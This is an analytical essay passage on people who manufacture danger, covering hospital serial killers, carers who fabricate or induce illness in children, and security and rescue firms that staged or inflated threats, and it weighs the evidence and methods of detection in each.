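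A doctor who wants admiration has to be seen saving the patient, while one who wants to discredit a colleague needs the emergency to happen in that colleague's care. Most of the prosecutors' allegations fit the second motive, but Jean-Claude Gandon, who survived a poisoning at 70, had Péchier as his own anaesthetist. Péchier might have poisoned one of his own patients to divert suspicion, but a theory that can explain attacks on both his colleagues' patients and his own is hard to disprove. "Thirst for power" is even vaguer and would fit almost any killer in Beine's series.

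The hero explanation has better support in Högel's case, because he gave it himself and his conduct fits it, but the evidence is not conclusive. The witness who compared him to a footballer was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, after Högel had become notorious. His attempts at resuscitation don't prove that he wanted to be a hero, since a nurse who let a patient die without trying would attract suspicion. And the thrill he described, like that of the bored volunteers who lit fires, comes from the emergency itself, whether or not anyone admires the rescuer.

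Yorker said in A&E's *When Healers Become Killers* (2018) that a love of creating crises had come up in other cases. She also described how colleagues, once they learn who the killer is, say they should have suspected. To separate what colleagues noticed at the time from what they worked out later, investigators need notes and complaints written before anyone was arrested.

### What exposed the killers

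Successful prosecutions in Yorker and colleagues' series combined several kinds of evidence, including confessions, positive toxicology results, eyewitnesses, and drugs or syringes from the defendant's home. In a German case reported by the BMJ, police found drugs in a nurse's flat, and he then confessed to killing ten patients.

Drug records can give an earlier warning if someone acts on them. Beine found grossly negligent handling of medicines at eight of the crime scenes. In three of the series, including Högel's, staff repeatedly reordered drugs that the killer had taken without authorisation, and nobody noticed that the patients did not need them. At Delmenhorst, somebody noticed that consumption of one drug had risen, but the committee treated it as a supply problem. Oldenburg's consumption of the same drug looked normal, so checking that drug alone would not have exposed Högel there.

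Laboratory tests can provide evidence that records can't, but doctors have to suspect a crime in time to order them. Beine judged that none of the post-mortem examinations in his 12 cases was thorough or competent. The BMJ quoted the president of the German Society for Forensic Medicine as saying that doctors carried out post-mortems in just 5% of suspicious deaths.

Unexpected emergencies are harder to dismiss in fairly healthy people than in the critically ill. At Oldenburg, the outside expert first thought 12 deaths suspicious, but all 12 patients had been critically ill, and he said any of them might have died anyway. That explanation isn't plausible for a child having his tonsils out. Survivors like Simard can also describe what happened to them and press for an explanation.

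Colleagues were often the first to suspect. In six of Beine's 12 cases they gave superiors specific warnings, and in at least five the killer already had a nickname such as "angel of death". Yorker told A&E that many cases came to light only when someone in a data department noticed a rise in deaths. People can also misread such figures, as happened in the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, which a later section covers.

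### Why it took so long

In one of Beine's cases, managers reprimanded employees who had raised concerns several times. In another, nursing managers said they had not reacted because of their workload. Several killers said they had taken their colleagues' silence for agreement. That claim is self-serving, but Beine did find signs of connivance at two hospitals.

*Patient Homicides and Organisational Silence in Hospitals*, a study of a nurse in Wuppertal, argues that a hospital's structure and unwritten rules can explain silence about patient killings, whoever works there. The American cases support this. Charles Cullen, a nurse who pleaded guilty to killing 29 patients in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, escaped detection by changing employers despite numerous complaints. According to Popular Science, administrators at one hospital waited four months to report their fears about him, and five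 more suspicious deaths occurred in that time.

Some of this reluctance comes from practical concerns rather than cowardice. Andrea Sattinger, a medical journalist, describes hospitals weighing patients' safety against the risk that a dismissed employee will sue. She also quotes a doctor who advises colleagues to pay attention to their suspicions but to expect most of them to be wrong. A nurse who reports a colleague is therefore likely to be wrong, and she has to keep working with that person.

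The Oldenburg hospital responded by planning an anonymous reporting system, so that staff could raise concerns without going through their superiors. It had already begun to monitor death rates in every department, although Tenzer said those rates would not have revealed Högel. Yorker and colleagues recommended tracking injectable drugs more closely. Tenzer was wary of locking them away, because staff treating a real cardiac arrest need them within seconds.

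## Caregivers who fabricate or induce illness: what hidden cameras and follow-up studies show

A parent can usually make a child ill at home, unseen, whereas a nurse who stops patients' hearts works among colleagues who may notice how often it happens. The doctors who then treat the child rely on the parent to tell them what happened.

In 1977 the British paediatrician Roy Meadow described in *The Lancet* parents whose lies had led doctors to carry out many harmful procedures on their children. He called this "a sort of Munchausen syndrome by proxy". He later gave misleading statistical evidence at Sally Clark's murder trial, which a later section covers.

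British doctors now use the term "fabricated or induced illness". The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's guide for children's doctors, *Fabricated or Induced Illness by Carers (FII)* (2009), applies it when a caregiver presents a healthy child as ill, or a sick child as sicker than he is, and this harms the child. The College dropped Meadow's term because it sounded like a psychiatric diagnosis of the parent and drew attention away from the child. Many American doctors prefer "medical child abuse", which *Fabricated or induced illness in children* (Lazenbatt and Taylor, 2011) links to a 2009 textbook.

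Psychiatrists have a separate diagnosis for the adult, "factitious disorder imposed on another", which depends on the adult's motives. Social workers don't need this diagnosis to conclude that someone has abused a child, as Cording and Carter (2021) point out in *Medical Child Abuse including Factitious Disorder Imposed on Another*, a review for New Zealand's children's ministry.

A mother who smothers her baby and then calls an ambulance, hoping to be praised for saving him, has manufactured a danger. If she instead puts blood on his nappy and reports a haemorrhage, she has fabricated one. The distinction matters less here than it did for the night guard who reported imaginary burglars, because a doctor who believes the mother may operate on the baby unnecessarily.

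### What the caregiver gains

Meadow thought the mothers he described wanted to draw attention to their own needs. The parent of a seriously ill child gets sympathy from relatives, time from specialists and a reputation for devotion. *Covert Video Recordings of Life-threatening Child Abuse* (Southall, Plunkett and colleagues, 1997), the best-known study of such parents, noted that some implied or claimed that they had saved their baby's life. One mother had invented a seven-year-old daughter who was dying. She obtained a blank death certificate and told the local newspaper that a burglar had taken the girl's photograph.

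This reward often doesn't depend on ending the danger. A firefighter has to put the fire out to be a hero, but a mother gets hospital staff's attention for as long as her child is ill and may lose it when the child recovers. One of the College's warning signs is a caregiver who reports new symptoms as soon as the old ones clear up. Only caregivers who expect credit for a rescue or recovery fit the definition of manufactured danger exactly.

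Some caregivers have other motives. The College mentions parents who exaggerate a child's illness to claim disability benefits, and who may avoid doctors altogether. Southall and colleagues thought some mothers had harmed a child to hold on to a partner. One mother took her daughter to hospital after the girl had three episodes on the evening her partner said he was leaving. Lazenbatt and Taylor found little systematic research on motives, so nobody knows how common each one is.

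Doctors can do much of the harm without knowing it. One girl in the study by Southall and colleagues weighed only 7.7 kg at three and a half. Her doctors gave her growth hormone injections and tested her bone marrow before a hidden camera recorded her mother putting disinfectant into her feeding tube. Even when a parent only lies about symptoms, doctors can injure the child with painful procedures, such as lumbar punctures, while giving the parent the attention they want.

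### Thirty-nine children on film

Between 1986 and 1994, Southall and colleagues secretly filmed 39 children aged 2 to 44 months at two English hospitals, one in London and one in North Staffordshire. Doctors had referred 36 of them because of episodes in which the children reportedly stopped breathing, changed colour or went limp. In 37 cases, social workers, doctors and other professionals had first met and agreed that only filming could confirm or rule out abuse.

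Each child stayed in a private room with a parent. The parents knew that monitors were recording the child's breathing and oxygen levels, but they didn't know about the four cameras and a microphone in the ceiling. Two observers watched from a nearby office.

The cameras recorded abuse in 33 of the 39 cases. In 30 of them, a caregiver suffocated the child, usually with a hand, a pillow or clothing. The other three cases involved a mother who broke her baby's arm, a mother who hit her child and invented a medical history, and the woman with the disinfectant. Half of the children were under surveillance for 29 hours or less. Criminal courts convicted every caregiver filmed suffocating a child.

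Most of the children were asleep or lying quietly when the attack began, so they had done nothing to provoke it. One caregiver stopped suffocating a child and began cuddling him when a nurse came in. But the cameras also recorded cruelty that could not have won anyone's sympathy, such as a father repeatedly pinching a six-week-old boy to wake him. Southall and colleagues thought all the abusers were seeking attention, but they avoided Meadow's term because it did not cover everything they saw.

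The researchers compared the filmed children with 46 others who had needed resuscitation for episodes with a proven natural cause. Monitor recordings made during an episode showed that the cause was epilepsy in nine of these children and breathing problems in 37.

| | Filmed children | Children with natural causes |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding from the nose or mouth with an episode | 11 of 38 | 0 of 46 |
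| Median age at first episode, counted from the due date | 3.6 months | 0.3 months |
| Premature birth | 3 of 39 | 27 of 46 |
| Siblings who had died suddenly | 12 of 41 | 1 of 52 |

Bleeding appears to be a strong but imperfect sign of suffocation. Only nine of the 30 children whom the cameras showed being suffocated had bled in earlier episodes, so a baby who hasn't bled may still be in danger. And finding no bleeding in 46 other children is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% among babies who aren't being suffocated. Suppose one in 20 babies who have such episodes is being suffocated. Out of 1,000 babies, about 15 of the 50 victims would bleed, but so could about 60 of the other 950. In that worst case, four out of five babies who bled would have innocent parents.

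Twelve siblings of the filmed children had died, and doctors had put 11 of those deaths down to sudden infant death syndrome, the term for a baby's sudden, unexplained death. After the filming, four parents admitted suffocating eight of these 11 children, according to the paper, but its list of siblings shows no four families with more than seven such deaths between them. The twelfth child had supposedly died of gastroenteritis, but a court found that her mother had poisoned her with salt.

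An earlier death in the family probably helped make doctors suspicious, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups but can't explain the confessions.

Psychiatrists diagnosed personality disorders in 23 of the abusive parents. This finding is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't investigate the backgrounds of the parents in the comparison group.

### What the cameras could and couldn't prove

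The study proved beyond reasonable doubt that some apparently devoted parents suffocate their children and then present them as ill. Before the filming, many doctors and judges found this almost impossible to believe.

The 33 abused children in the study by Southall and colleagues came from a group about whom several professionals already had strong suspicions, so the study does not show that doctors who suspect a parent are right 85% of the time. It also does not show how common this abuse is. Southall and colleagues warned that doctors elsewhere had learned about the filming and were almost certainly more likely to send them suspicious cases.

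A recording that showed no abuse did not prove a parent innocent either. One couple left after three hours, and two years later the mother admitted that she had suffocated the baby. Another mother was not recorded suffocating her child, but a court later found that she had killed her three previous babies. A third mother learned about the cameras when a member of a pressure group phoned to warn her.

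Estimates of how common the abuse is vary widely with what the surveys count. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health describes a British survey from the early 1990s that included only cases serious enough for a formal child-protection meeting. It found about 0.5 cases a year, including poisonings and suffocations, for every 100,000 children under 16. A survey in one Manchester health district covered any family whose behaviour around illness worried professionals. It found 89 per 100,000 over two years, an annual rate almost 90 times as high. The British survey missed undetected cases, while the Manchester survey must have included some parents who were merely anxious.

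### Filming a child who is in danger

When a parent began to suffocate a child, the observers had to wait long enough to record evidence before staff stepped in. Southall and colleagues allowed at most 25 seconds, which they thought would produce a recording that could convince a court. They also thought it was safe, because earlier recordings had shown that the first signs of oxygen shortage in the brain appeared after 60 to 70 seconds.

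Hidden filming was not entirely safe for the children. One mother broke her three-month-old baby's arm before anyone stopped her, and the team then told observers to step in earlier if violence seemed imminent. The log for the six-week-old boy records that on the second day his father held a hand over the boy's mouth for 25 seconds, stopping when he heard a noise outside. The filming continued, and on the sixth day the father covered the boy's nose and mouth.

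The researchers argued that the alternative was worse. Four of the children already had brain damage or epilepsy from earlier suffocation, and most would have gone home with the same parent. Courts had returned some children in other cases where the team was just as suspicious but had no film. This is a good reason to want proof, but a weaker reason to leave a parent alone with a baby after the first recorded attempt, unless the courts would have ignored that recording.

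The parents did not know they were being filmed. A British judge ruled that a doctor could film without parental consent if it was essential to the child's treatment and there was no risk of serious harm. The second condition is hard to meet when the doctor is filming because the parent may try to kill the child.

Some defence witnesses argued that the strain of being in hospital had driven parents to abuse their children. Southall and colleagues rejected this, pointing out how soon most of the abuse took place. The hidden filming was also not entrapment in the sense used earlier, because nobody encouraged the parents to do anything.

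The team had to stop using the method in its own hospital, which it blamed on hostile media coverage. Nurses had served as the observers there because the local police said they couldn't do the work. According to Lazenbatt and Taylor, British rules now require the police to lead any covert filming and the hospital trust's chief executive to approve it. They add that doctors should consider it only when they can't settle their concerns in any other way.

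### Taking the child away from the parent

A removal test, in which doctors separate the child from the suspected parent and see whether the emergencies stop, seems simpler and kinder than a hidden camera. One girl in the study by Southall and colleagues was growing and developing slowly at 11 months, but improved when she was away from her mother. Hidden cameras later recorded the mother suffocating her, and the mother admitted to 12 such attacks.

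However, children also get better for other reasons. Southall and colleagues used separation as a test for three children whom they couldn't film. In court, expert witnesses argued that the children had outgrown the problem. That was possible, since many premature babies do outgrow pauses in their breathing. One girl who was filmed had reportedly had 17 episodes beforehand. She had none in 15 days on camera and none after she went back to her parents. Either she had outgrown the episodes or the investigation had frightened someone into stopping.

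A short separation from a parent proves little. If a child has episodes at random, once every ten days on average, there is about a 50% chance of a week without one. The chance of a month without one is only 5%, but a month gives the child more time to recover naturally, and it is a long time to keep a baby from a parent who may be innocent.

When hospital staff separate a child from a parent, they may also stop a medicine or change the child's feeds. If the parent was the only person reporting the pain or vomiting, the reports will stop when she leaves, even if the symptoms continue. Doctors therefore need to compare episodes that nurses saw themselves before and after the separation.

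The test would be more convincing if the emergencies started again when the parent came back. Doctors who suspect poisoning can't ethically arrange that, but engineers can do the equivalent with a software agent (described in a later section). Even a relapse after contact with the parent can mislead doctors. In 1989, doctors in Missouri concluded that Patricia Stallings had poisoned her baby son, Ryan, with antifreeze. He recovered and went into foster care, then fell ill again and died after she had visited and fed him. A jury convicted her of murder.

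By then Stallings had given birth to another son, who went straight into foster care. Doctors found that he had methylmalonic acidaemia, an inherited disorder that makes acids build up in the blood. New tests showed that Ryan had also had the disorder, and that laboratories had mistaken one of those acids for an ingredient of antifreeze. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 1991. The removal test had wrongly implicated Stallings, and the mistake came to light only because she had another child with the same disorder, whom she could not have poisoned.

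### Putting the records together

A parent who moves between hospitals can present each one with a single puzzling illness. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health therefore considers the most important diagnostic tool to be the "chronology", a dated list of everything the child's family doctor, hospitals, therapists and school know about the child's health. Cording and Carter report that specialists generally consider such an exhaustive review the most robust way to detect the abuse.

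The reviewer looks for reports that can't all be true. For example, a parent may describe heavy bleeding in a baby who never becomes anaemic, or a daily illness that the child's teachers have never seen. Siblings' records can help too. Southall and colleagues found that in most of the families they filmed, individual professionals had already had serious concerns, often without knowing about each other's.

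Records can also make an innocent parent look guilty. The College lists symptoms that occur only around one caregiver as a warning sign, but young children spend most of their time with one caregiver. If a mother is with her baby 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance she will be present for all of ten unrelated episodes. Whether anyone else saw an episode begin is more useful evidence. Friends and relatives may honestly say they witnessed an episode even though the parent called them in halfway through to help with the resuscitation.

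Children with rare diseases also see many doctors and have long, confusing records. A chronology can show that a parent's account is false, but a strange history may only mean that nobody has found the right diagnosis.

### Suspecting too many parents

The College's 2009 guide gives five possible explanations for a child's unexplained illness. The parent may be anxious, may mistakenly believe that the child is ill, may be deceiving the doctors, or may have a psychiatric illness, or the child may have an unrecognised disease. The College advises doctors to begin by assuming that they don't know the cause, and to work as hard at ruling abuse out as at confirming it.

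It also warns them not to wait until they have excluded every possible disease, because each extra test may harm a child whose parent is lying. But skipping a test might mean missing another child's disease.

In 2021 the College replaced that guide and introduced the category of "perplexing presentations", which covers children whose reported symptoms doctors can't explain but who don't seem to be in immediate serious danger. Doctors are supposed to agree with the parents on a plan for getting the child back to normal life, and to consider involving social services if the parents won't support it.

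The psychologist Fiona Gullon-Scott and the social worker Cathie Long argued in 2022 that the new guidance's warning signs lacked good evidence and would bring many innocent families under suspicion. Parents of autistic children and of children with poorly understood illnesses often seek several opinions and argue with doctors, so they can easily show the same signs as an abuser. Supporters reply that the category lets doctors help a child early without accusing anyone.

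The critics are right that the evidence is weak. Lazenbatt and Taylor had noted ten years earlier that nobody had systematically evaluated whether official guidance helped professionals detect this abuse. To find out how many innocent parents would be wrongly suspected because of a warning sign, researchers would have to apply it to a large group of children with unexplained symptoms and follow them until the cause was clear.

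Child-protection doctors reply that missing a case can be deadly, and several follow-up studies support them. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health describes one that traced 30 children still living with the parent who had abused them. Ten had suffered further fabricated illness, and there were other concerns about eight more. In a review of 451 published cases, 6% of the children had died, though doctors are more likely to publish the worst cases.

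Another follow-up, which checked for misdiagnosis, found that after a median of two years none of the signs and symptoms that had led to the diagnosis had turned out to come from a natural disease. This suggests that confirmed diagnoses are reliable, but it doesn't show how often a first suspicion is right. Doctors may also stop looking for a disease once they believe a parent has been lying.

A correct diagnosis doesn't always require separating the family permanently. One specialist unit, which had chosen families that seemed likely to improve, recommended that ten of 13 children go home to their parents after treatment. It found that the children were generally doing well about two years later.

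### Maya Kowalski's case

In 2016, ten-year-old Maya Kowalski arrived at Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital in Florida in severe pain. Her mother, Beata, asked the staff to give Maya high doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic other doctors had used to treat her. The staff suspected medical child abuse and reported their suspicion. A court then ordered that Maya stay at the hospital, away from her mother, who later killed herself.

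In 2023 a jury awarded the family $211 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal (2025). The trial judge cut the total by $47.5 million but denied the hospital a new trial, according to WUSF's *In 'Maya' case, judge lowers jury award* (2024).

Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on 29 October 2025 in *Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital, Inc. v. Maya Kowalski* (2025). Florida requires hospitals to report suspected abuse and protects those that do so in good faith. The court held that this protection also covered the hospital's part in carrying out the orders that kept Maya there, and barred nearly all the family's claims, according to Bloomberg's *Florida Hospital Wins Relief in Suit Over Child Abuse Reporting* (2025). The family can still seek a new trial on other claims, including battery, medical negligence and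 the deliberate infliction of emotional distress on Maya.

In January 2026 the appeal court refused to reconsider its reversal of the $213 million award (Bolado, 2026, *Fla. Court Won't Rehear Reversal Of $213M 'Maya' Award*). In April a trial judge denied the hospital's request to move the retrial to another city. The hospital has also asked for a ruling that its good faith protects it from some of the remaining claims, according to Law360's *Hospital In 'Maya' Case Acted In Good Faith, Fla. Court Told*.

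These rulings concern what a hospital should have to pay if it acts on a suspicion that may be wrong. None of them decided whether Beata Kowalski had harmed her daughter. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, supported the hospital's appeal. A lawyer for the hospital told Court TV, in *Florida appeals court overturns Maya Kowalski's $213 million judgment*, that the decision sent a vital message to people with a duty to report abuse. But a Florida attorney argued in Bloomberg's *Tossing Damages in Florida Hospital Case Shakes Faith in Justice* (2025) that the reversal made it harder for ordinary people to hold powerful institutions to account.

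Protecting people who report a suspicion in good faith gives hospitals one less reason to keep quiet, as Niels Högel's managers did. But it also means that a parent whom a hospital wrongly suspects may get no compensation for the months she spent apart from her child.

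## Security firms and mountain rescuers in court

Many parents who make a child ill seem to want attention, whereas companies that sell protection want customers. Courts can examine the companies' sales emails, invoices and bank transfers. In several of the best-known cases, however, the danger was invented, or the money did not come from a grateful customer.

### The security executive who attacked a hospital

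In 2018 Vikas Singla was chief operating officer of Securolytics, an Atlanta firm that sold network security to the healthcare industry. On 27 September he disabled more than 200 phones that staff at Gwinnett Medical Center in Duluth, Georgia, used to communicate in emergencies. The same day he stole data giving the names, birth dates and sex of about 300 patients, and printed it on more than 200 hospital printers along with the words "WE OWN YOU".

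He then publicised the attack through an anonymous Twitter account he controlled, which in early October posted 43 messages saying the hospital had been hacked, each with a patient's details. Securolytics emailed potential clients to offer its services and mentioned the Gwinnett attack, according to the plea document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Executive Pleads Guilty to Hacking Hospitals*. Neighbours can see the smoke when a firefighter sets a fire, but managers elsewhere might never have heard about Gwinnett's phones without the publicity.

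The hazard was real, Singla hid his part in it, and he hoped to profit from it. The case departs from the definition only in that he seems to have sought business from other organisations that feared the same thing, not a fee for repairing Gwinnett's phones.

A grand jury indicted Singla in June 2021 on 18 counts. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the charges, but another judge rejected that recommendation in March 2023, and in November Singla pleaded guilty to one count of intentionally damaging a protected computer. *IT Security Company COO Pleads Guilty to Conducting Cyberattack to Win Business*, in the HIPAA Journal, puts the hospital's loss at $817,804.12 and says he agreed to repay it. Prosecutors recommended 57 months of probation, including home detention, partly because he had a rare and incurable cancer. *IT security exec sentenced for cyberattack on Georgia hospital*, in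 Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the judge sentenced him to two years of home detention in June 2024.

Repaying the loss, like forfeiting a salvage reward, is a weak deterrent by itself, so the threat of prison is also needed. The count Singla admitted carried up to ten years in prison.

### Mirai and the firm that sold protection

Paras Jha and Josiah White co-founded Protraf Solutions, a small American firm that defended websites against denial-of-service attacks. In such an attack, many computers flood a site with traffic until ordinary users can't reach it. They also created Mirai, malicious software that took over devices such as security cameras and home routers and used them to carry out these attacks. At its height, their network had more than 300,000 devices.

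According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the journalist Brian Krebs's website, Jha and White attacked organisations and then either demanded money to stop or tried to sell them protection. Demanding money to stop an attack is extortion, so only the attempts to sell protection are examples of manufactured danger.

A firm that controls an attack can end it. Honest competitors can't promise that, so a customer who chose a supplier purely on results would tend to choose the firm behind the attack.

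Both men pleaded guilty in December 2017 to conspiracy over the botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Jha also admitted a series of attacks on Rutgers University between 2014 and 2016. The Justice Department's announcement of the pleas describes the attacks but not the protection business. Dark Reading confirms that the two men ran Protraf, but the account of their sales pitches comes from Krebs. He was not a neutral source, since Mirai had knocked his site offline for days. However, he had named both men as its likely creators eleven months before their pleas became public.

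During the attacks on Rutgers, where Jha was a student, the attacker taunted the university online and urged it to spend money on protection. This may have been a sales pitch or only mockery. The group's best-documented income came from using hijacked devices to imitate people viewing online advertisements, which did not involve rescue. They received about 200 bitcoin, worth over $180,000 in January 2017.

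### Helicopter rescues in Nepal

In March 2026 Nepali prosecutors charged 32 people with organised crime and offences against the state over helicopter rescues of foreign trekkers. Police alleged that three helicopter companies, three hospitals and more than a dozen trekking companies had worked with guides and insurance agents to cheat travel insurers. *Nepal charges 32 in fake rescue scam* (Pokharel, 2026) reports that nine of the accused were under arrest and that the court listed the rest as absconding. No verdict seems to have followed.

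Most of the alleged conduct was exaggeration or fabricated danger. *Inside Nepal's fake rescue racket* (Prasain, 2026) describes tired trekkers who, with their guide's encouragement, pretended to be ill to avoid walking back. Guides told other trekkers with a headache or tingling fingers that they could die without a helicopter, although these symptoms are common above 3,000 metres and usually pass with rest or a gradual descent. Operators allegedly put several passengers on one flight and billed each insurer for the full flight, turning a $4,000 charter into $12,000 in claims. Security cameras filmed tourists drinking beer in a café at times when they were recorded as receiving hospital treatment.

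Police gave figures for three rescue companies, covering 2022 to 2025.

| Company | Allegedly fake rescues | All flights | Share | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Rescue Service | 171 | 1,248 | 14% | $10.31 million |
| Nepal Charter Service | 75 | 471 | 16% | $8.2 million |
| Everest Experience and Assistance | 71 | 601 | 12% | $1.153 million |

The claims add up to about $19.7 million, which matches Pokharel's total of more than $19.6 million. The last figure in the table comes from Everest Chronicle's *Nepal Police arrest rescue operators over fake helicopter evacuation scam* (2026). Prasain gives $11.04 million for the same company, probably by mistake, since that figure would raise the total to almost $30 million.

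Even $19.7 million is hard to reconcile with 317 fake rescues, because it averages about $62,000 each. In one of the most blatant cases the police documented, which involved four tourists on a single flight, the rescue and hospital bills came to $42,990. The $19.7 million may therefore include claims for genuine flights. Everest Chronicle's *Nepal probes $6.4m fake rescue racket, seeks prosecution of 33* (2026) gives a much lower figure in its headline, or about $20,000 a rescue.

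### Did guides make trekkers ill?

If guides deliberately made healthy trekkers ill, they manufactured danger. Prasain's March report said the police investigation cited at least one case of baking powder in a trekker's food. It also said some guides had given trekkers acetazolamide, a drug that helps prevent altitude sickness, with too much water to bring on symptoms. News outlets abroad repeated the claim about food. The Star's *Nepal charges 32 over fake helicopter rescue scam* attributed it to investigators.

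On 3 April the police unit in charge, the Central Investigation Bureau, said it had so far found no evidence of adulterated food and called the reports of poisoning "extremely misleading and baseless", according to Everest Chronicle's *Nepal Police refute food-poisoning claims in fake rescue probe* (2026). The Week's *No, Nepal's Everest guides did not poison climbers* (2026) traced the claim to one guide who was not a defendant and had told investigators only that he had heard of such things. It also reported that the allegation was not part of the 748-page charge sheet. Three days later Prasain (2026), in *Nepal Police bureau dismisses trekker poisoning claims as issue makes global headlines*, wrote that it was part of the charge sheet. Both could be nearly right if the charge sheet repeats the guide's remark without accusing anyone of poisoning.

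The story is older than that guide's statement. A government committee set up in 2018 said it had received many complaints that operators served adulterated food to collect commissions on the evacuation. But the complaints could all repeat one rumour, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory test or medical record to support them.

The denial should also be treated with some caution. It came at the start of the spring climbing season, when the tourist trade had a lot to lose, and the bureau warned that spreading misinformation could be a crime, which might discourage witnesses. But the police were already prosecuting these people and had good reason to add a poisoning charge if they could prove one. The drug is even weaker evidence of a plot, since tingling and frequent urination are its ordinary side effects and an honest guide could have handed it out.

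### Commissions and distant insurers

According to Prasain, hospitals paid trekking companies 20 to 25% of what the insurer paid in return for supplying the patient, and paid helicopter operators the same amount. A pilot quoted in the British Mountaineering Council's *How helicopter rescues in Nepal are revolutionising* said that a company might charge a client $1,500 for an Everest trek and make $2,000 or $3,000 from the helicopter if the client fell ill.

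Honest agents could also collect the money. Nepali Times describes one who brought a genuinely sick client to a private hospital in Kathmandu and was offered an envelope containing 150,000 rupees. An agent could learn that a sick trekker brought in more money than a healthy one without joining a conspiracy. The commission rose with the bill, so a company gained by making the illness look worse as well as by calling the helicopter, just as the volunteers near Ragusa earned more when a fire took longer to put out.

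The trekkers were best placed to complain, but they had little reason to because someone else was paying, which is ordinary moral hazard. Some operators allegedly offered trekkers cash to take part.

Most travel policies require a call to the insurer before any evacuation, but many high valleys have no phone signal. By the time an insurer in Britain or Australia hears about the case, the patient is usually in a Kathmandu hospital. The insurer or its agent then asks a local assistance company to check the invoices and medical reports, but that company may depend on the same hospitals and helicopter operators for business.

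Each insurer also sees only its own bill, so an invoice for a whole helicopter looks normal unless someone compares it with three others for the same flight. If insurers shared flight records, they could catch such double billing fairly easily, but the records would not show whether a guide had frightened a healthy passenger into boarding.

### Tiversa and LabMD

A security firm that finds a leak and offers to fix it may be doing the owner a favour, as researchers do when they report software flaws for bug bounties. The owner still has to trust the firm's account of how bad the leak is.

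In May 2008 a security company called Tiversa told LabMD, a cancer-testing company, that it had found a file on about 9,300 LabMD patients on LimeWire, a network used mostly to share music. The file included Social Security numbers. Tiversa claimed to have traced copies to four internet addresses linked to identity thieves. LabMD declined to buy Tiversa's services, and Tiversa gave its evidence to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which brought a case against LabMD in 2013.

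Richard Wallace, a former Tiversa employee, testified in May 2015 that nobody had found the file at those addresses. He said his boss had told him to alter Tiversa's data and make up the list, and that Tiversa had reported LabMD in retaliation for refusing to buy, as the law firm ZwillGen (2015) recounts.

According to Wallace, Tiversa took a real but limited exposure and fabricated a much more serious danger. He said the motive was revenge. The sale had already fallen through, so Tiversa could no longer expect LabMD to reward it for a rescue. A firm known to report companies that turn it down might still find the next one easier to persuade.

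Tiversa told Reuters that it had acted legally and that Wallace had fabricated his testimony because he was angry with his former employer. When staff of a congressional committee also accused it of misconduct, Tiversa called their charges "100 percent false", according to TribLive's *Former Tiversa employee at center of House probe of Pittsburgh firm*. Tiversa sued LabMD and Wallace. It also cited Wallace's drink-driving arrests, but these have little bearing on whether he made up a list of addresses.

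The FTC's chief administrative law judge, Michael Chappell, believed Wallace. In November 2015 he called Tiversa's evidence "unreliable" and "not credible", in passages the FTC quoted, and found no proof that anyone but Tiversa had downloaded the file. By then the agency's staff had decided not to rely on some of the Tiversa evidence, according to The National Law Review's *Administrative Law Judge Dismisses FTC's LabMD Complaint* (2015). These findings count heavily against Tiversa, but the case was about LabMD's conduct, and no court convicted Tiversa of anything in it. Chappell dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that LabMD's security was likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

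In July 2016 the FTC's commissioners reversed his decision, ruled that LabMD had failed to adequately protect its data, and ordered it to set up a new security programme. A federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out that order in 2018. According to Justia's summary, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court found that the order required LabMD to meet a standard of reasonableness too vague to enforce. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent, and its decision did not depend on whether Tiversa had lied.

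LabMD had closed long before, and its owner, Mike Daugherty, blamed the expense and distraction of the case. The accusation harmed the company even if no thief ever had the file.

### Incident responders who joined the attackers

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for the firm DigitalMint. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2023 the two men and Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint negotiator, attacked several American companies themselves. They used ransomware from the criminal group ALPHV, or BlackCat, and agreed to give the group 20% of any ransom.

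One victim, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million. After the group's cut, each man's share was roughly $320,000. The other victims didn't pay, and the attackers caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty, and in April 2026 a federal judge sentenced each to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

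The crime was extortion, as prosecutors charged, because the medical company knew that it was paying its attackers. The case resembles manufactured danger because the defendants worked as rescuers, secretly caused real harm and took money for ending it. Goldberg's job gave him useful skills, but the money he admitted sharing was a ransom. He would have manufactured danger if he had attacked a company in the hope that it would hire Sygnia to clean up.

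Martino also betrayed clients who had hired DigitalMint after other attacks. The attackers paid him for telling them how much the clients' insurance would cover and how much the clients were prepared to pay. Five clients paid a total of $75.25 million, including $26.79 million from a nonprofit, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. In July 2026 the judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

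Martino's clients already had an emergency when they hired him, and he made it more expensive. The attackers paid him to push up the ransoms that his employer was paying him to keep down.

His clients would probably have paid something anyway, so it is impossible to say how much of the $75.25 million he cost them. A hospitality company offered $1 million during its negotiation and eventually paid $16.48 million. His leaks might account for much of the difference, but nobody knows what the attackers would have accepted from an honest negotiator.

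### How the schemes came to light

One of Mirai's victims was Krebs, a journalist who investigates cybercrime. He spent four months searching criminal forums and interviewing people before he published Jha's and White's names in January 2017.

Wallace testified seven years after Tiversa first contacted LabMD. Until then, an outsider would have struggled to show that the list of addresses was false, because the evidence was in Tiversa's database.

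The Justice Department's *Chief Operating Officer of network security company charged with cyberattack* does not explain how investigators identified Singla, whom they charged almost three years after the attack. His sales emails helped establish a motive, but they probably wouldn't have exposed him, since honest security firms also mention recent attacks when seeking customers.

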